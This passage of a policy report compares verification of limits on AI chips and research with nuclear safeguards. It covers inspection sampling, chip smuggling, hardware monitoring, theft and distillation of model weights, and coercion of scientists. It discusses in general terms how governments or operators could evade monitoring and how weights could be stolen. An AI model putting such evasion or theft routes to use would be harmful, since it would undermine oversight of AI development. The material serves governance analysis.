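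Environmental sampling has no close counterpart for chips. An IAEA inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that stopped years ago. Ansari treats monitoring of electricity use as the nearest equivalent, and satellites with infrared cameras can also detect the heat from a large data centre. But both methods work only while the chips are running, and neither can distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate modelling, without other evidence. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

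### How many chips inspectors would have to check

An operator who has secretly sold 1,000 chips will still declare 100,000, so inspectors have to compare the list with the racks. They can do it with a small random sample. The number of checks is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of items on the list, d is the number missing, and β is the chance that inspectors are willing to accept of overlooking the diversion entirely. If inspectors pick n of the N items at random, each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being on their list of items to find, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d missing chips escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

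If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips are missing, inspectors need to check 299 of the declared chips to have a 95% chance (β = 0.05) of discovering that at least one is missing. The number of checks needed rises steeply when fewer chips are missing.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
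| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends far more on the share of chips missing than on the length of the list. If 10,000 chips are missing from a list of a million, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The formula assumes that each check would expose a missing chip, which a glance at a closed server would not do. If a check catches a dummy or an older substitute only half the time, inspectors need about 600 checks. The formula also assumes that chips go missing independently, but a smuggler is more likely to take whole servers, each with eight chips. If inspectors save time by opening 38 servers and counting all 304 chips inside, they have about a 68% chance of missing the theft of 125 servers. To reduce that chance to 5%, they have to open about 300 servers.

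Nuclear inspectors derive d, the number of missing items that would matter, from the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If a store has 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, d is four cans, and inspectors have to check 264 of them. For chips, someone has to judge how many would be dangerous in the wrong hands. That number is large for a new frontier model, so a modest inspectorate could do the checks. If 6,000 missing chips were enough to matter, inspectors could cover a world stock of ten million with about 5,000 checks, provided that every chip was on the list.

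### Iraq's undeclared programme

Random checks can't cover items that were never declared, and Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Within months they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Baker thinks Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

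After the international reaction to its invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take declared uranium from a safeguarded reactor for a bomb. According to Baker, it gave up only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. With good accounts, inspectors would have discovered the theft at their next inspection, but that might have been too late.

The IAEA had the right to request special inspections at undeclared sites, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. In response to Iraq, it approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must report activities that the older agreements left out, such as uranium mining. To resolve a suspicion, inspectors can visit almost any location in the country, take environmental samples and interview people. The notice period for some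 inspections fell from 24 hours to two. In return, the IAEA relaxes its routine checks once it is confident that the country has no secret facilities.

Baker knows of no major failure under the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat the system, and it still depends heavily on outside help. By his count, the IAEA has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The leads in Syria, North Korea and Iran came mainly from national intelligence agencies, and inspectors got into Iraq only as a result of a war.

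An agreement on chips would need a similar right to visit suspected data centres at short notice, but governments might not use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state can't refuse, but no government has ever requested such a visit.

### Smuggled chips

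Undeclared chips are already a problem for the United States, which is trying to enforce its export controls without a chip registry. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100, that would be about 5,300 chips.

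A month earlier, federal prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with conspiring to send chips to China. According to the indictment, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China. The authorities stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors said that in both cases the exporters had lied about the goods or where they were going.

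Court cases give only a minimum for the amount of smuggling, since nobody knows how many smugglers the authorities have missed. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote in 2025 that most assessments found the diversion "relatively small and insignificant". The 5,300 chips are a small share of the world's stock, but under the threefold-a-year assumption used earlier, about 6,000 H100s could reproduce a 2025 frontier model by 2028, so even this one network was dealing in quantities that could matter.

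A registry that began at the factory would make such smuggling much easier to detect. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). If inspectors had a list of that many chips and asked the registered owners to produce a random sample of about 2,300, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of 5,300 smuggled chips. A single missing chip could be an innocent loss, so it would start an investigation rather than prove a crime. Chips sold before the registry opened would be missing from it, although Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could trace many of them afterwards.

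Inspectors could also check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A software version could be ready fairly soon, but one that resisted tampering by a determined owner would need hardware changes.

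### Finding out what the chips are doing

Nuclear inspectors mostly need to know that material is still where it should be, because plutonium in a sealed can isn't part of a bomb. But an AI operator can break the rules without moving a chip, since the same machine can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. AI inspectors would therefore have to check how operators use their chips as well as how many they have.

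Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They break verification into four questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Are there large clusters the operator never declared? A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so improving the other three adds little protection.

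They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own. The first uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to each other. With both in place, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used to train a model. Inspectors could test the model without seeing its weights, which would partly address the worry that they might learn secrets.

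Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But it is designed to protect customers from hackers, while a government that wanted to cheat would own the chips and could take them apart. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. If a flaw is in the hardware, owners may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

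Two of the other layers use separate devices attached to the chips, so inspectors don't have to trust the chips themselves. In one, a network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors check whether the sample matches the declared work. Tapping all of this traffic would require redesigning some of the hardware next to the chips, and possibly making millions of taps.

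In the other approach, sensors measure power use and similar signals. Inspectors also repeat randomly chosen stretches of the declared training on chips they trust, to check that the results match. If the work took longer or used more electricity than it should have, the chips were probably doing something else as well. These estimates are imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared work could go unnoticed, and that matters more as models come to need less compute.

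The last three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. All three are well established elsewhere, and governments could apply them to AI quickly. A frontier model takes a lot of people to build. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large secret project would involve many people who could reveal it. Financial rewards can encourage them to come forward. Scher points to the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and that will get easier as AI systems take over more of the work.

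### Which tools are ready

Ansari takes an engineering approach to the same problem, rating 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring and export controls are usable now. A chip registry and software that checks chips' location could be built with ordinary engineering work. Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, proofs that a model came from a particular training run, and hardware off-switches still need research. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have said.

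Combining the three papers gives roughly this picture.

| Tool | In use today | Prototype or limited version | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure boot and confidential computing, for ordinary security | Certificates for some workloads, trials of confidential tests | Certificates covering all of a large cluster's work |
| Counting operations on a chip | Counters meant for debugging | None | Meters that resist tampering |
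| Checking a chip's location | None as a treaty tool | Software that times replies, close to ready | Versions that resist a determined owner |
| Network taps | None for this purpose | None | Taps between servers or individual chips |
| Power monitoring | Site electricity meters | Software that recognises AI training | Sensors that account for all of a cluster's work |
| Repeating parts of training | None as an inspection tool | Research methods, not yet secure | Trusted clusters where inspectors could do it |
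| On-site inspection | Routine at nuclear sites | None | Treaty inspectors in AI data centres |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Common in other fields | None | Formal programmes for AI staff |
| Automated review of research code | Tools that find bugs | None | Tools that report rule-breaking to inspectors |

Prototypes can look better than they are, because researchers often test them on people who aren't trying to cheat. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, for example, but Ansari found no systematic test of it against users disguising their work.

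With the major exception of physical inspection, the tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, and that it would take another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Even if work began now, the meters would not be in place until some time between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks other countries could be making their own advanced chips as early as 2032, in which case a handful of companies could no longer put meters into nearly all of them.

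A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands one by one would be slow and hard to hide. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's own standard, under which hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. Sabotage at the design stage is a more serious danger, because one hidden flaw could affect every chip a factory makes.

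### Verifying limits on research

Limits on computing power become less effective as researchers find ways to do more with less of it, so some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, lists 28 ways to check that researchers comply. This would be much harder than monitoring large training runs. He cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips.

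Eight chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Random checks wouldn't help much either, because inspectors would have to check about 31,000 chips from a list of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing that eight are missing.

Scher has two main answers. The first is for inspectors to review the code for all training on big clusters and look for undeclared methods. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. The second is to watch the researchers. Scher and his co-authors have estimated that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI. Inspectors could work full-time inside the main AI companies, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI tools could screen the companies'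 code for forbidden work.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements of compliance would be simple to introduce, whereas checking what chips are doing needs much more development. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it gets harder if AI systems learn to do AI research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, so inspectors would learn little by watching researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate this work, so it is risky to base an agreement on how many people can do it today.

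### Could AI verification become as manageable as nuclear verification?

Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear agreement succeeded despite one at least as great. His optimism depends on finding a way to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, which they can expand when they have the political will. He points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and that IAEA inspections began with research reactors before they covered a country's whole nuclear industry.

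His claim holds up well for counting chips. Chips are discrete items, few factories make them, and a few thousand random checks would expose a large diversion. Finding large undeclared sites also looks about as hard as it was with nuclear plants. The sites would leave no stray particles for inspectors to find, but inspectors could use satellite images and electricity records, and intelligence agencies would have the same reasons to help.

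The claim is much weaker for checking what chips do. The 2025 paper led by Baker found that engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the technology needed to do this. The nuclear record offers little reassurance, since no nuclear inspector has had to work out what a legitimate machine was calculating.

Inspectors of AI chips would also have less time than nuclear inspectors had. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stayed the same while they negotiated. If the compute needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 700 in six years. An agreement on the largest training runs could start with chip counts, site visits and whistleblowers, and add better tools as engineers finish them. Verifying a ban on small-scale research would require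 more than nuclear inspectors have ever done.

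## Keeping models and research secrets from spies

A government that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips used to train it, and one that steals a better training method gets more out of the chips it has. Spies could therefore help a government get around limits on chips even if every chip in the world were counted. The better AI companies kept their secrets, the harder this would be.

Spies can try to steal a model's weights or the research and engineering knowledge behind it. A rival company can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without spying inside the company that built it.

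| Target | What the taker gains | What the taker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished model, without the cost of training it | Chips to run it for many users, and the skill to build its successor |
| Research and engineering secrets | Fewer wrong turns, and more capability from each chip | Chips, and the practical skill behind the documents |
| Abilities, through distillation | Part of a stronger model's performance, cheaply | The original weights, and the research that produced them |

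Stolen weights are most useful to a thief with few chips, whereas research secrets become more useful the more chips the thief has. For example, a training method that is three times as efficient lets 10,000 chips do the work of 30,000, but it is useless to someone with no chips.

### Copied weights leave no gap in the accounts

If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a plant that should hold 405 kg, the next stocktake will show 397 kg. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an audit would find nothing missing. The company can discover the theft only by catching the thief, noticing unusual activity in its access records, or recognising its model when someone else uses it. Even if the company recovers a stolen disk, it can't undo the theft, because the thief may have kept another copy.

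The file is also small. Developers usually store each weight in one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes. That is still a lot of data to move unnoticed, which gives defenders some help. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to transfer.

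Stealing the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model from the earlier example would save a thief nearly $700 million in computing costs, before counting salaries and failed experiments. Training it takes 160,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or about 346 million chip-hours, and renting an H100 cost roughly $2 an hour in 2025.

The thief would still need chips to run the model. A trillion one-byte weights fill the memory of 13 H100s, so in practice each copy needs two eight-chip servers. A government with 10,000 chips could run 625 copies, each handling many requests at once. That would probably be plenty for an intelligence agency but far too few for a large country's businesses, so chip controls would still be somewhat useful after a theft. If open-weight models trail the frontier by several months to a year, the thief mostly gains early access to capabilities that would soon be free to download. Those months could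 still matter a great deal if the model can find unfixed software flaws.

No company or government has publicly confirmed that spies have stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest public cases are leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. In 2024 the head of Mistral, a French company, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Neither model was at the frontier, and no foreign government is known to have been involved. The lack of a confirmed theft is less reassuring than a clean audit at a nuclear plant, because a company might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

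### What atomic spies and A. Q. Khan delivered

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American who had joined the laboratory at 18, passed on information about the same design. Neither knew the other was spying, so the Soviets could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

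Estimates of the time this saved range from about one and a half to three years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb, which implies that the intelligence saved two or three years.

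It saved no more than that because Fuchs could describe the bomb but couldn't supply the plutonium. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a production reactor and separate the plutonium from its fuel. The reactor started up in June 1948, and the test followed 14 months later. Stolen AI research would help a rival in much the same way, by showing its researchers what works, but they would still need to find the chips. Stolen weights would be more like the bomb itself, because the model would already be trained.

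A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole knowledge of how to enrich uranium. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to make highly enriched uranium in the first half of the 1980s. Khan and his network of suppliers later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

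Khan's customers made very different progress with what they bought. Iran obtained its first designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, though it had suspended the work for a time under diplomatic pressure. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges, along with documents on bomb design, but had assembled only small test groups of machines when it gave up the programme in December 2003. It had few engineers who could keep thousands of centrifuges spinning, and designs and parts were not enough without them. Such engineers rely on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

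AI companies also rely on tacit knowledge, for example in keeping a training run going when some of its thousands of chips fail at random. This reliance probably protects their research better than it protects their weights, because running a finished model is much easier than making one. Khan's career also shows that a thief can become a supplier. He needed factories and shipping agents to spread centrifuges, but someone who stole weights could publish them worldwide in an afternoon.

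### The Google and OpenAI cases

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. The documents described hardware and software for training and running models, not the models themselves. They covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them.

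Papers like these would most help a company that had thousands of chips but couldn't get them to work well together. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's own company, Zhisuan, that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Libya's experience suggests that this would be much harder than the document implies. Zhisuan developed a software platform meant to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but there is no public sign that it built anything on Google's scale.

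On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The order concerned Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023, but his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, which prosecutors had presented to the jury, dated from late 2023.

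On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his own conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes.

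On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms tied to him: Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified measures in response, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

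Courts had little more success against the people who stole nuclear secrets. Prosecution may deter other thieves, but it comes too late to protect what has already been stolen. Fuchs was sentenced to 14 years in 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because officials had not properly served him with the summons.

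The OpenAI case is still only an allegation. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team found the device on 30 September and that the Justice Department arrested him on 9 October. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for illegally intercepting conversations, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. The charge carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and on 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

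Prosecutors say they found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They accuse him of recording dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they also say a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to come home and join an AI project there.

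Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no malicious intent. They said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to a motion quoted by CNBC and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. He faces no espionage charge, and OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

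If the allegations are true, the recordings would contain plans and opinions rather than technology. They could still be valuable, since a rival that knows which research directions a company has abandoned can avoid wasting chips on them. Prosecutors say he installed the device two days before OpenAI found it. But if he really recorded meetings for three weeks, most of the recording went unnoticed.

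Neither case establishes that a foreign government ran a spy inside an AI company. Both concern employees who had legitimate jobs, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos, and security measures aimed at outsiders do little to stop such people. In July 2026, before the OpenAI case became public, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

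### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation has no close nuclear counterpart, since a customer can't learn to build a reactor by buying its electricity. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, estimates that the six extracted billions of fragments of text over millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

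They call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". That could be true even though ten billion fragments would be less than a thousandth of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Most training text comes from the web and teaches a model general language and facts, while a strong model's worked answers can teach it to reason, write software or carry out long tasks. At $15 per million fragments, a common price for a strong model's output in 2025, ten billion cost only $150,000.

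The advisory says that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. It calls the widely quoted $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 misleading because the figure leaves out the value of the distilled data. Distillation therefore weakens chip controls, but the copying company still needs a large number of chips to make a capable model that it can train on the answers.

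Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek published R1. The list may also cover models used for later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about exactly who copied what.

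China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The fuller statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* adds that American companies have reported distilling Chinese models extensively, and that American user agreements contain unfair geographic restrictions. Much of this defends distillation rather than denying that Chinese companies did it. The technique is ordinary, as the ministry says, and the agencies also accept that it has legitimate uses. They object that the Chinese companies breached the terms of use to get access, and China's published models don't come with the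 same restrictions.

On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A company that only distilled would tend to stay behind the model it copied, but one that used distillation to catch up cheaply could spend the savings on its own research and then get ahead.

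The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The last measure could leave honest customers with worse answers and no idea why. A company could also protect its best model well by keeping it to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

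In 2024 Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
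| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable agencies | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

Even a level 4 attack would cost only one-seventieth of the $700 million needed to train the example model. A government that couldn't buy enough chips at any price would have still more reason to steal the weights. Export controls therefore increase the incentive for theft, so laboratories need better security as the controls tighten.

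Companies seldom give themselves a RAND level in public, so outsiders have to infer it from the attackers they say they are ready for. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, it said the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically targeted the company, which suggests roughly level 3 at best. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but a recommendation doesn't show what the company has achieved. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic still cited that judgement when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

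So the laboratories' statements suggest that they have prepared mainly for criminals, while theft by a state would matter most to an agreement between rival powers. Attacks may also be starting to need less human work. RAND measured them partly by the skilled people and years of work they require, and AI agents can now do some of that work. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack. That is more than the number of people in RAND's level 5 operation, although the agents were surely less capable than a thousand of a state's best hackers.

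### What secrecy costs an agreement

Tight security slows a rival down but also makes the rival harder to reassure, a lesson two studies draw from the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) concludes that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part when governments try to jointly control a dangerous technology. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) also weighs the costs of secrecy.

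In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was finished, hoping that early openness would make joint control possible. They refused. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, but Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Secrecy had hurt American diplomacy without hiding the project from the Soviet government, the one the Americans most wanted to keep it from.

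The discovery of the spying made cooperation even harder. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, four months before the United States presented its plan for international control, and strengthened those in Congress who opposed sharing anything. That August, a new law barred the government from sharing bomb secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the weapon. A confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights could similarly affect talks about AI by discrediting anyone who proposed letting foreign inspectors in.

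Governments also have reason to suspect inspectors of spying. In early 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. Iraq had plenty to hide, but its longstanding complaints about such spying were partly justified.

The problem is worse in an AI data centre, because inspectors need to see some of what spies want. Ding's documents described how Google links thousands of chips and divides work among them. An inspector checking whether a cluster had done only its declared work might have to learn some of the same things. A laboratory that tells each employee only what the job requires limits the damage a spy like Fuchs could do, but it also leaves fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

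Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure plutonium from weapons inside a sealed container without revealing the weapons' design. Inspectors would see only whether the contents passed agreed tests, such as containing more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The three parties demonstrated prototypes but never used them in real inspections. Confidential computing could do a similar job for AI. In both cases, the host has to trust that the device reveals only the test results, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't tampered with it.

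## Protecting researchers from kidnapping and coercion

A spy can copy a file in minutes, but practical skill stays with the people who learned it. A government that wants that skill has to hire, capture or coerce them, and one that only wants to deprive a rival of it may kill them. Governments have done all of these things to nuclear and rocket scientists.

There is no public record of anyone kidnapping an AI researcher for AI secrets. So far AI staff have faced threats from angry strangers and, in China, travel limits set by their own government.

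### Capturing Germany's scientists

From late 1943 the US Army's Alsos mission followed Allied troops through Italy, France and Germany to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Papers it found in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that German physicists were years behind. The mission carried on, partly to keep German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet Union, and in May 1945 it captured Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist.

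Britain held Heisenberg and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first doubted the news, and that evening he greatly overestimated the uranium a bomb would need. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better figure. The Allies learned how little the Germans had known, and kept the ten scientists from the Soviets. But Heisenberg's quick correction suggests that some expertise loses its value once everyone knows that something can be done.

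The Americans had earlier considered kidnapping or killing Heisenberg. In October 1942 the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf suggested kidnapping him when he visited Switzerland, but nothing came of it. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. By Berg's account, he carried a pistol and had orders to shoot if he concluded that Germany was close to a bomb. He heard nothing to suggest that it was, and he did not shoot. Killing Heisenberg would have achieved nothing, since Germany hardly had a bomb programme to stop. Governments that overestimate a rival's AI work could likewise attack its researchers needlessly, without someone like Berg to correct the mistake.

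The Soviet Union took people on a much larger scale. On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops began removing about 2,500 German specialists and about 4,000 of their relatives from the Soviet zone of Germany, mostly without warning. Most of the specialists worked on aircraft, rockets and other military equipment. The rocket engineers helped the Soviet Union build a copy of the German V-2, but Soviet designers kept them away from their own main projects, and most were sent home during the 1950s.

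Most of the German nuclear specialists had gone to the Soviet Union a year earlier, some willingly. Nikolaus Riehl showed Soviet factories how to make pure uranium metal in quantity. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked in Soviet captivity for a decade and spent years of it developing centrifuges. After the Soviet Union released him in 1956, he rebuilt his design in the United States, largely from memory. The centrifuges that A. Q. Khan later copied at Urenco descended from that design.

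The United States mostly offered contracts instead, and brought in about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists after the war. One group, under Wernher von Braun, later built the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Comparing the two countries' results isn't a fair test of hiring against coercion, because von Braun's group included many of Germany's senior rocket engineers. But a government can trust willing specialists with its secrets, and the Soviet Union never trusted its captives with its own.

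### Whether killing scientists slowed Iran

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranians with links to nuclear work and wounded a fifth. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons research. Iran blamed Israel, which didn't officially claim the killings at the time. In June 2025, Israel openly targeted scientists while bombing nuclear sites. Joshua Zarka, its ambassador to France, said Israel had killed at least 14 of them.

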